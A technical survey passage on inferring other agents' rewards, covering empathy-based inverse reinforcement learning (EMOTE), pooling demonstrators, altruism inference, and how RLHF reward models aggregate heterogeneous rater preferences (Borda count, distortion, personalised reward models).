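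The learner and the agent it models share the same possible states and actions. The modelled agent follows a fixed policy, and the learner sees its states and actions but not its rewards. The learner also has an action-value function Q, trained on its own rewards. The method works as follows:

1. An "imagination network" takes the other agent's state and outputs an altered version of it.
2. A copy of the learner's Q scores each action in the altered state.
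3. Training adjusts the imagination network so that the other agent's actual action scores highest, while penalising changes to the state.
4. The learner treats these scores as the other agent's action values and works back to its rewards with R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ max Q(s',a'), where the maximum is over actions a' in the next state s'.

The training loss is (1 − δ) × action error + δ × change to the state. As δ approaches 1, the network leaves the state as it is, and the learner attributes its own values to the other agent. A smaller δ gives the other agent's behaviour more influence.

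Senadeera and colleagues tested EMOTE in grid worlds where each agent collects pellets of its own colour. In one game, the learner could take a short cut by stepping on pellets that belonged to two other agents. Its training reward combined its own rewards with those it inferred for the others:

| How the learner modelled the others | Games won | First agent's pellets taken | Second agent's pellets taken |
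|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 95% | 2.38 | 1.66 |
| EMOTE, altering one square at a time | 93% | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| EMOTE, altering the whole image | 93% | 1.75 | 1.08 |
| Relative entropy, an earlier method | 94% | 1.90 | 1.26 |
| Hand-written swap of pellet colours | 91% | 1.75 | 1.08 |

The pellet counts are uncertain by about 0.3, so the last four rows are hard to tell apart. The advantage was clearer in the inferred rewards, which were more consistent than those of the earlier methods. The altered states were also easy to interpret. The imagination network usually turned the other agent's pellets into the learner's colour and the learner's pellets into bare floor.

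In another game, one of the other agent's pellets lay behind a locked door that only the learner could open, by stepping on a button in front of it. The other agent walked towards the door much as the learner walks towards a pellet, and the imagination network sometimes turned the button into a pellet, mistaking a means for something valuable in itself. This mistake may have made the learner more helpful, since it opened the door in about 40% of games, compared with 19% when it used the hand-written colour swap.

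Senadeera and colleagues say that EMOTE solves the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning by inferring a unique reward function. The formula in step 4 gives exactly one reward function for each Q, but the other agent's Q is derived by assuming that the agents are analogous. If the other agent's rewards were all one fifth as large, like the second angler's, it would behave the same way and EMOTE would infer the same rewards. The grid-world tests could not reveal this error, because the researchers judged the inferred rewards partly by how closely they resembled the learner's own. They acknowledge that the method can fail when the other agent's goals are more complex than the learner's or of a different kind, such as exploring instead of collecting.

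### Systems since EMOTE

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) warns that feeding another agent's state into one's own network assumes that the two have similar tasks. Its method instead evaluates the other agent's state with value functions trained on randomly generated rewards. The observer therefore does not assume that the other agent shares its goal, but it cannot learn the other agent's goal from random rewards.

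*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) comes closest to the regression example. Each agent fits a model of its own reward by squared error, using only its own experience, and then applies the model to what it sees happen to others. Every observation is centred on the agent it belongs to, so the model has no feature showing whose experience it is, and its predictions necessarily carry over to others. Training doesn't correct this, because no agent labels another's experience with its own reward.

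In one game, five agents eat apples that stop growing unless somebody cleans a river. When every agent gets 1 per apple, the estimates of other agents' rewards correlate with the true rewards at 0.98 to 0.99. This setup makes the similarity assumption true by design, so the result shows that the regression works but doesn't show that real agents are similar.

They then broke the assumption by giving two of the five agents a reward of 2 per apple. An agent that gets 1 still estimates that everyone gets 1, and an agent that gets 2 estimates that everyone gets 2. The agents still cooperated. Among agents whose concern for others was a dislike of unequal outcomes, the poorest agent's return was 224 when agents used their own estimates and 117 when they saw the true rewards. But even the agents that saw the true rewards did not share out apples according to how much each agent valued them. As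 Mohamed and colleagues point out, the experiment therefore could not show how much the wrong estimates would harm agents that acted on such differences.

They suggest that an agent could start from its own reward model and correct it by watching what others do. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, apply a similar idea to policies. Their observer starts with networks from an agent that has learned to collect food, and training penalises changes to the weights. It then watches an agent that heads for one edge of a grid, along with a decoy that moves at random. After 35 episodes, its imitation of the edge-seeking agent performed almost as well as that agent did.

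The method initially assumes that the observer and the other agent are similar, but evidence can overrule that assumption. Kuhn and colleagues tested whether the observer could reproduce the other agent's behaviour. Many different reward functions would explain the same behaviour, so this test can't show whether the observer inferred the right one. They have not yet tested how the method's performance changes as the two agents become less alike.

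## Several demonstrators: pooling them or telling them apart

An observer often has short records from many people instead of a long record from one. Google's route model pools such records to fit one set of rewards. Estimating separate rewards for each person instead takes far more data per person.

### Pooling like-minded demonstrators

Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, study pooling when demonstrators want roughly the same thing. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the pay and free time that come with a job. Each demonstrator's weights are a shared underlying set plus random noise. Each demonstrator acts perfectly on its own weights, and the observer sees one episode from each.

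The observer adds up the discounted features in each episode, averages these totals over all demonstrators, and looks for a policy that produces the same average. Because return is a weighted sum of the feature totals, this policy's return under the underlying weights equals the demonstrators' average return. With three features and γ = 0.9, the theorem requires about 80,000 episodes of 38 steps to guarantee a return within 1 of that average with 95% confidence, on a scale where no return exceeds about 17. In two grid worlds, 50 episodes of 30 steps were enough to make the policy's return almost identical to the demonstrators' average.

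The demonstrators' average can still fall well short of the best policy. With d features and normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the shortfall is at most proportional to dσ, and adding demonstrators does not reduce it. In a sailing grid world, the average return was 14.27 at σ = 0.5 and 9.84 at σ = 1.

A small example shows how the average can mislead. Suppose the underlying weights on pay and free time are both 1, and each person's weights vary around them with a standard deviation of 1:

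| Job | Pay | Free time | Value under the underlying weights | Share who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| B | 2 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 1/3 |
| C | −0.9 | 2 | 1.1 | 1/3 |

Job A is clearly the best, but people who lean towards pay choose B and people who lean towards free time choose C. A policy that copies the average scores 1.4 instead of 2. An observer who knows how much the weights vary can do better by searching for the underlying weights that would produce the observed share of people choosing each job. Noothigattu and colleagues tested this method on similar problems with 500 demonstrators, and the method found the best action even when few of them chose it.

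They also argue that in the worst case no method can beat the average. Their proof adds features on which the jobs swap roles, so that B is the balanced job on the second pair of features. A is best if only the first pair matters, and B is best if only the second does. They say that a third of the demonstrators choose each job in both cases. But this ignores the noise that their assumptions put on the two weights that are zero. With that noise, 41% would choose A and 24% B in the first case, and the reverse in the second, so the observer could tell the cases apart. The observer could not do so if people disagreed only about the features that matter and the observer did not know which those were.

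Other pooling methods assume that demonstrators want the same thing and differ only in skill. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) makes this assumption, as does the feasible-set method of Kim and colleagues. In the feasible-set method, a new demonstrator is certain to narrow the set if it does enough that the others did not and its stated limit is low enough. Suppose the earlier demonstrators used 20 combinations of state and action, and the new one spends 40% of its discounted time on other combinations. If rewards are scaled to add up to 1, a stated limit below 0.4/20 = 0.02 guarantees that the set narrows. If the demonstrators want different things, methods that make this assumption treat differences in taste as differences in skill.

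### Why each agent needs its own record

Suppose a million people each choose once between a train and a bus, and 60% take the train. Everyone might take the train with a probability of 60%, or 60% of people might always take it while the rest never do. The record is the same either way. A second choice from each person would separate these two explanations, since 48% of people would switch under the first and nobody would under the second. But two choices still reveal little about any one person.

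If people are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, a person who takes the train with probability p values it log(p/(1 − p)) more than the bus. The typical error in estimating this difference from T of that person's choices is about

1 / √(T × p(1 − p)).

For p = 0.6, the true difference is 0.41, and the typical error in estimating it is 0.20 after 100 choices and 0.02 after 10,000. After one choice, the best-fitting difference is plus or minus infinity. The number of other people does not affect these results.

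Statisticians call this the incidental parameters problem, which Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described in 1948. *Indirect Inference for Nonlinear Panel Models with Fixed Effects* (2022) explains that errors in the individual estimates can also distort the estimate of something all agents share. Suppose everyone chooses twice, and a discount makes the train worth 1 more to everyone the second time. Among people who switch, 73% switch to the train, whatever their individual tastes. A model with a separate taste for each person fits a switcher best when the train's value is −D/2 before the discount and D/2 after it, where D is the estimated value of the discount. To match the 73%, D/2 must be 1. The estimated discount is therefore 2, twice its true value, however many people there are.

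*Binary choice logit models with general fixed effects* (2025) reviews ways to remove individual tastes from the calculation. In this example, the observer can look only at the switchers and estimate the value of the discount as log(0.73/0.27) = 1, which is correct. This method does not recover each person's taste, which is often what the observer wants to know. *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018) points out that the problem also disappears when the number of agents stays fixed and each agent's record grows.

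An identity feature has the same limitation. With one label per agent, a regression predictor can only repeat that label, including any error in it.

### Partial pooling

A compromise is to move each agent's estimate towards the group average, and to move it further when the agent has less data:

estimate = k × agent's own average + (1 − k) × group average,

where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²/T). Here τ is the standard deviation of true utilities between agents, σ is the standard deviation of the error in one label, and T is the number of labels from the agent. Suppose the group average is 2, τ is 1 and σ is 2. The mean squared errors are then:

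| Labels per agent | Agent's own average | Group average | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |

Partial pooling reduces variance but adds bias, and the bias is largest for unusual agents. If an agent's true utility is 5, the estimate averages only 2.6 with one label and 4.4 with sixteen. Having many agents does help here, because the observer can learn the group average and τ from them.

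In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) apply this idea to demonstrators without reward labels. They assume each demonstrator's reward function comes from a population whose make-up is also unknown. They estimate the population from all the demonstrators' behaviour and use it as the prior for each individual. One version assumes Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, and another requires only a prior on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy.

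The observer can also sort demonstrators into a few types. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a method by Babes and colleagues that alternates between assigning episodes to groups and fitting a reward function to each group. Such methods can separate only agents that behave differently, so they would put the two anglers from the first section in the same group if they had only actions to go on.

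### Own taste or concern for a partner

An agent's behaviour may also depend on who else is present. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a crossing and each can swerve or go straight. An observer who only sees the first driver swerve while the second goes straight cannot tell what the first would do against someone who swerves. Fu and colleagues suggest watching the same agent with different partners.

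New partners can also show whether an agent is acting for itself or for others. Suppose an office worker chooses whether to open a window. Opening it is worth d more to the worker than leaving it shut, and e more to the person sharing the office. If the worker gives the other person's utility a weight of α, the difference that governs the choice is

d + αe.

Suppose the observer knows e for each partner and knows that the worker is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. With a partner for whom e = 2, the worker opens the window 95% of the time, so the difference is 3. Many combinations of d and α explain this, including these three:

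| Worker | d | α | Difference when e = 2 | Difference when e = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Considerate | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Spiteful | 5 | −1 | 3 | 6 |

The worker then shares the office with someone who dislikes the draught (e = −1) and opens the window half the time, so the difference is now 0. Subtracting d − α = 0 from d + 2α = 3 gives 3α = 3, so α = 1 and d = 1.

The two partners must have clearly different stakes. If e had been 2 and 1.9, an error of 0.1 in either measured difference would have changed α by 1. The worker must also care equally about both partners. Otherwise d could be 2, with a weight of 0.5 on the first partner and 2 on the second.

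### Inferring altruism from changes of group

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, solve a harder version of this problem, in which the observer doesn't know the partners' rewards either. In a group of n agents, agent i acts on the reward

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (average of the other agents' rewards).

Here rᵢ is the agent's intrinsic reward, what it wants for itself, and λᵢ is its level of altruism. An agent with λᵢ = 0 is selfish, one with λᵢ = 1 gives the average of the others' rewards as much weight as its own, and one with a negative λᵢ is hostile. Each intrinsic reward depends only on the state and that agent's own action, so an agent helps or harms others by changing the states they will face, for example by leaving an ingredient within a colleague's reach.

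The theorem assumes that each agent is Boltzmann-rational given how the others behave, and that the observer knows β and every agent's exact policy. Each agent's partners are part of its environment, so a new group can replace the second environment in the earlier identification results. If the observer sees every agent in two groups that pass a similar rank test, it can identify the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. In two-player games, three agents who play in all three possible pairs can be enough.

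Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) give the full proof in an earlier version of their paper. It shows that if an observer assumes the wrong altruism level for an agent, no single change to the agent's own rewards, its partners' rewards or the values of the states can compensate for the error in every group. The proof requires the partners' expected rewards to vary between states, because otherwise the agent's altruism would not affect its behaviour.

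Real records are limited, so their main method is Bayesian and has two steps:

1. For each group, draw many policies that are plausible given the recorded actions.
2. Draw intrinsic rewards and altruism levels, favouring those under which each agent's policy is close to a Boltzmann-rational response to its partners.

The second step measures closeness by KL divergence and does not require the agents to be exactly Boltzmann-rational. Unlike a more direct method, it does not have to solve the whole game again for every candidate. In the first experiment, the main method took 384 seconds and the direct one took 6,200 seconds.

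That experiment used random games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four agents played in all four possible groups of three, and each method received 200 episodes of 1,000 steps in total. The table gives the mean squared error in the altruism levels, scaled so that random guessing scores 1:

| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step method | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct method | 0.040 | 0.059 |
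| MAMQL, an earlier method | not tested | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL, an earlier method | not tested | 3.313 |

The direct method did well even with one group, perhaps because the limits and priors on the rewards ruled out many alternatives. It was less reliable in four-player games, where its errors grew as it received more episodes.

The second experiment simulated a kitchen with 3,420 states, in which two of three chefs work each shift. One chef wants to deliver soup, one wants to cook it, and one wants to do both. All were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the chefs' intrinsic rewards from 1,000 episodes, then replaced one chef with an artificial partner whose altruism level they could set. They measured error as the gap between the remaining chef's return and what it would have been if the partner had known the true rewards.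 On their scale, the error was 0.025 when the observer had seen all three pairs and 0.330 when it had seen only one.

With MAMQL the error was 0.450, and making the artificial partner more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes made things worse. A more altruistic partner tries harder to get the chef the rewards it has inferred, and those rewards are wrong if it has mistaken hostility for the chef's own tastes.

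These demonstrators were simulated agents that followed the assumed choice rule. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior on rewards nearly uniform, the estimates of the intrinsic rewards were no better than random guesses. The model also assumes that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards, which is more plausible for old colleagues than for strangers. A new chef, for example, may block the cooking pot without knowing that anyone else wants to use it.

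## Preference judgements with and without the rater's identity

Companies that train chatbots ask raters to pick the better of two answers to the same question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these judgements, then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. The judgements come from many people, and the reward model usually receives no information about who made each one.

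### Regression on wins and losses

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer.

Most reward models connect scores to judgements with the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

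P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β absorbed into the scores. In the simplest reward model, an answer's score is a weighted sum of its numerical features, so the difference between two scores is the same weighted sum of the feature differences. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting the weights is an ordinary logistic regression, with feature differences as inputs and a label of 1 if A won and 0 if B won.

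Training looks for the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable. For a label y and a predicted probability p, it minimises

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The best prediction is still the average label, even though this loss is not squared error. If 60 of 100 raters choose A, the loss is lowest at p = 0.6, which requires A's score to be log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than B's. As before, the judgements identify only differences in score.

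A 60% chance of choosing A indicates a mild preference in a single rater who follows the formula, but among many raters it may just be the share who prefer A, however strongly they feel. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) points out that comparison data encode a preference probability for each pair, whatever model produced them.

### The Borda count theorem

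Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the scores mean when raters differ. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that the fitted scores rank the options by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited judgements, with every pair of options compared equally often, and a model that can give each option any score. The name "Borda count" comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival.

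The proof starts by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. For each option a, this gives

Σ_c 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(c)))) = Σ_c p(a,c),

where p(a,c) is the share of raters who prefer a to c. The right side is a's total share of wins, and the left side is the total that the scores predict. Suppose a had a higher Borda count than b but no higher a score. The left side would then be no larger for a than for b, but the right side would be larger, which is impossible.

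Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A by 1 unit, 40% prefer B by 10 units, and nobody makes mistakes. B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher. If the minority preferred B by only 0.1, A's average utility would be higher by 0.56, but the judgements would be the same. No method could rank the options correctly in both cases from these judgements alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this, and also that least-squares regression on the utilities themselves would recover the average.

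They describe a similar case with a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. If the developers train on these users' judgements, the chatbot will mention the grants less often. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms students who need the money.

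With more than two options, the Borda count differs from majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that each rater contributes to an option's score the share of options she likes less, which cannot exceed 1 however much she likes the option being scored. In one simulation, they numbered the options from 0 to 1. An option numbered a was worth a to everyone if a was below 0.8. Above that, it was worth 2a to half of the raters and nothing to the rest, so the average was still a. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which gives an option worth 0.9 on average a score of 0.5, lower than the 0.6 it gives an option worth 0.5 to everyone.

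The two rankings do agree if raters' departures from the average are independent across options and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. The theorem also implies that raters can gain by lying. A rater who wants A to win and sees B as its main rival can help A by judging B worse than options she actually likes less.

### The 2023 experiments

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested language-model reward models on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For half of the dataset, raters had judged which answer was more helpful, and for the other half, which was less harmful. A model trained on both halves does not see which question the rater was answering. The researchers then used prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

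| Judgements used in training | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses the paper's method, which predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that the judgements depended on something missing from the input. The cautious score is the first percentile of that distribution, so it penalises answers on which the two halves of the data conflict. In another version of the method, the share of variation explained by the answers was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, but only 0.53 for both together. The method therefore detected the mixture without labels for the two criteria.

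### How much average utility anonymous data can lose

The choices of noisy raters partly reveal how strong their preferences are. If everyone in the 60/40 example is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the first group chooses A 73% of the time and the second almost never does. A then wins 44% of comparisons, and the reward model correctly ranks B first. But if the first group makes up 70% of raters, A wins 51%, although average utility still favours B by 2.3. This happens because the second group already chooses B nearly every time, so a stronger preference for B would hardly change the data.

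Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the result can be. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that every rater has the same β. If each rater makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

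(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

At β = 10 this limit is about 5, so for some populations no method gets more than a fifth of the possible average utility. A voting rule called maximal lotteries reaches the limit. It picks a random mix of options that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. The Borda count's distortion is at least about β, twice the limit. In practice, developers also keep the trained chatbot close to the original model. Gölz and colleagues show that with this restriction the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, while a method based on maximal lotteries keeps its guarantee.

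The Borda count also depends on which comparisons the developers happen to collect. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of rater:

| Answer | Utility to first type | Utility to second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If answer 3 makes up 2% of the sampled answers and the other two are equally common, answer 2 gets the highest learned score. If answer 3 makes up 4%, answer 1 does. More data would not change either result. Shirali and colleagues also estimated utilities for political groups from 1,519 questions in surveys by the Pew Research Center. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each option appears in comparisons could change the Borda ranking.

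### What labels from identified raters add

Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous judgements cannot determine the ranking by average utility, even when the raters are noisy. They then ask how much information about the raters would be enough.

The smallest addition to anonymous preference data is a link between two judgements by the same person. Such pairs are enough to estimate the variance across raters in how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct a chatbot's training approximately. In a simulation with 40 possible answers, ordinary training favoured a compromise between three types of rater, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average utility.

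With a judgement from every type on every pair, an exact method exists. For Boltzmann-rational raters with β = 1, each rater's odds of choosing A are exp(d), where d is how much more she values A. If we keep only the pairs on which everyone agrees, the odds that the unanimous choice is A are the product of the individual odds:

exp(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

A panel that represents the 60/40 example has three raters from the first group and two from the second. The sum is 3 × 1 − 2 × 10 = −17, and dividing by five gives the correct average of −3.4. But such a panel is unanimous in only 2% of trials, and unanimous for A in about one trial in 1.2 billion.

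Shirali and colleagues compared reward models trained on anonymous and unanimous labels, using real conversations relabelled by three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for the one trained on unanimous labels. To get unanimous labels, the researchers resampled the simulated raters' judgements until the raters agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

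They also prove that, with more than three types of rater, any method that trains the chatbot directly on such judgements and converges to the right answer must discard every disagreement. A developer who knows each rater's type can avoid this by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

### Firm camps and coin-flippers

Before fitting separate models, a developer would want to know whether raters have different tastes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that anonymous judgements cannot settle this. For a given pair, a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and each rater has an average, m. The mean of m across raters, μ, is the overall direction of preference, and the variance of m, τ, measures stable disagreement. Anonymous judgements identify μ but not τ.

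A 50/50 split, for example, could come from any of these populations:

| Raters | τ | Two different raters disagree | One rater gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half always choose A and half always choose B | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Half choose A 80% of the time and half choose it 20% | 0.36 | 50% | 32% |
| Everyone flips a coin | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The difference between the last two columns is always τ/2. Asking some raters the same question twice therefore identifies τ, just as a second journey separated firm preferences from random choice in the earlier train and bus example. This assumes that the two answers are independent given the rater. Someone who flips a coin the first time and then repeats her answer from memory would look like a member of a firm camp.

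A forced choice can also hide people who have no preference or consider the question unanswerable. Repeated judgements don't separate these people from those who waver between A and B, but letting raters abstain does. Saravanan and colleagues simulated a developer who has to choose between averaging out the noise, personalising the answers, and asking for more information. With only anonymous judgements, the developer did little better than chance. The developer reliably made the right choice when raters answered repeated questions and could abstain.

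In the 60/40 example without noise, repeated judgements would reveal two groups with consistent preferences, but not that one group prefers its option by 1 unit and the other by 10.

### Reward models that adapt to the rater

A personalised reward model takes information about the rater as an input. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, note that if 51% of people prefer one answer, a model that always picks it leaves the other 49% dissatisfied every time. Their model, built at Google DeepMind, computes the reward as

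r_h(answer) = w_h · φ(answer).

The features φ are the same for everyone, and rater h has her own weights w_h. Training learns both, using an anonymous ID for each rater. For a new user, the features stay fixed and a logistic regression estimates her weights from a few judgements.

The researchers tested this on simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten judgements from a new user, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. The language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance with the same ten examples. Adjusting the last layer of a reward model trained without IDs did not improve it.

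Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the whole population. Part of the bound shrinks only as the number of raters grows. For a fixed number of judgements, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different rater. This result concerns how well the training data represent the population, though, and estimating one person's weights still takes several judgements from that person.

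Results with real raters have been much weaker. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, had a language model briefly describe each user from their past choices, then use the description to predict new ones. They tested the method on disputed comparisons from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. When Llama 70B made the predictions, the best version of the method raised accuracy on PRISM from 54.4% to 57.8%. Giving the model the user's demographic details instead resulted in 53.9% accuracy. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on each dataset, with no information about the rater, was more accurate than all of these.

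Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each rater's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part, so they could measure what the personal part adds. They used PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset with a median of 225 judgements for each of the 200 raters they selected. The table compares accuracy on new judgements from both studies:

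| Raters | Without rater information | With rater information |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with opposed tastes (Eldagla and colleagues) | 52% | 91% |
| Community Alignment (Eldagla and colleagues) | 67% | 67% |
| PRISM, trained 70B model (Ryan and colleagues) | 63.5% | 64.0% |
| Chatbot Arena, trained 70B model (Ryan and colleagues) | 71.5% | 72.2% |

The differences in the last two rows are well within the margin of error. Eldagla and colleagues found no gain even among raters with at least 200 judgements. Adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%, which shows that their method could find personal tastes. They caution that real raters may have weaker preferences, or preferences that the model's features don't capture.

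They also found that the released code for LoRe, an earlier personalised model, stored rejected answers with extra brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify them by their punctuation. Fixing this error cut LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%.

Other recent gains have been small. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) split 21 raters into two groups and got accuracies of 53.2% and 52.7%, against 52.1% for one pooled model. *P-GenRM* (2026) combines a user's history with the histories of similar users. For users with little history, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.638 with the correct ones, compared with 0.600 for a much larger general model.

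Personal information helps far more when it states what the user wants. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), each test question comes with criteria drawn from a user's stated needs. Reward models that did not see the criteria chose the right answer 70 to 75% of the time, because personal needs overlap with general standards such as clarity. A model that saw them scored 98 to 99%. A rater's ID cannot provide such criteria, and it gives no information about a new rater with no recorded judgements.

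### Absolute anchor questions

Comparisons leave the level of the scores open. A reward model that also predicts how much opinions vary, like one version of the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, has another ambiguity. If each answer's utility follows a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s, the probability of preferring answer 1 depends on

(r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²).

Doubling every r and s leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) remove both ambiguities in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* by asking two absolute questions about each answer, such as "is it acceptable?" and "is it good?" A "yes" to either question means that the utility exceeds a fixed threshold.

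If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of judgements put an answer above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 1. If 69% put another answer above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its mean is also 1, but its standard deviation is 2. Direct comparisons between the two would split 50/50, which would not show that opinions on the second answer vary twice as much.

Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better-trained chatbots on four datasets with divided opinions. Existing datasets rarely include absolute labels, so the researchers took these labels from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. The scale therefore comes from those models rather than from the people who made the comparisons.

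Asking people directly causes a different problem. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic ratings, found that raters' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Some raters gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time, and others as much as 81%. If "good" means something different to each rater, the thresholds don't put their utilities on a common scale.

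### No common scale between raters

Suppose a developer has unlimited noisy judgements in the 60/40 example and knows who made each one. The first group chooses A 73% of the time, and the second chooses B 99.995% of the time. If everyone has β = 1, these figures correspond to utility differences of 1 and 10. But, as with the angler, strong preferences and steady judgement can produce the same choices, so the second group could equally have a utility difference of 1 and β = 10. Average utility would then favour A by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, instead of favouring B by 3.4.

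Knowing who made each judgement therefore lets the developer estimate each person's preferences on that person's own scale, but not how the scales compare. To compare them, the developer can assume that everyone has the same β or rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. In this example, rescaling gives everyone an equal vote and makes A the winner. The developer cannot tell from the judgements which approach is right.

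The unknown levels are less of a problem when ranking options by average utility. Adding 100 to one person's utilities raises the average for every option equally, so the ranking stays the same. The same addition could change a ranking based on the utility of whoever is worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's utilities avoid depending on the unknown levels. Using these sums still requires assuming that everyone's utilities are in the same units.

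*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines utilities as comparable when they can all be expressed in a common unit, and shows that amounts of money can fail this test. In its example, adding up money values across households favours a different policy from adding up comparable utilities. In the 60/40 case, suppose each person in the first group would pay £1 to get A instead of B, and each person in the second would pay £10 to get B instead of A. The average payment favours B by £3.40. But if the first group is much poorer, and a pound is worth seven times as much to each of its members as to someone in the second, average utility favours A.

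## What reward-labelled episodes leave undetermined

When raters only compare answers, their choices don't determine the scale of their utilities. Suppose instead that one person gives every episode an exact score, always in the same units. Even with many of these scores, an observer may not know how much she valued each part of an episode, or what she would do in a new situation.

### Totals without their parts

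Suppose she visits the kitchen once and the hall once in every episode, and always gives a score of 5. Regression then determines only that the two rewards sum to 5. Rewards of 1 and 4 fit perfectly, and so do −95 and 100. An additional episode with two visits to the kitchen, one to the hall and a score of 8 would show that the kitchen is worth 3 and the hall 2.

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study agents that learn from such totals. They point out that it is easier to score a whole car journey than every moment of it. Their method counts how often the agent takes each action in each state during an episode. The episode's return is the sum of each reward times its count, so the rewards can be estimated by an ordinary least-squares regression of the returns on the counts. This regression has a unique solution only if the counts are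 linearly independent across episodes, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero in every episode unless all the weights are zero. The kitchen and hall counts fail this condition because kitchen visits minus hall visits is always zero.

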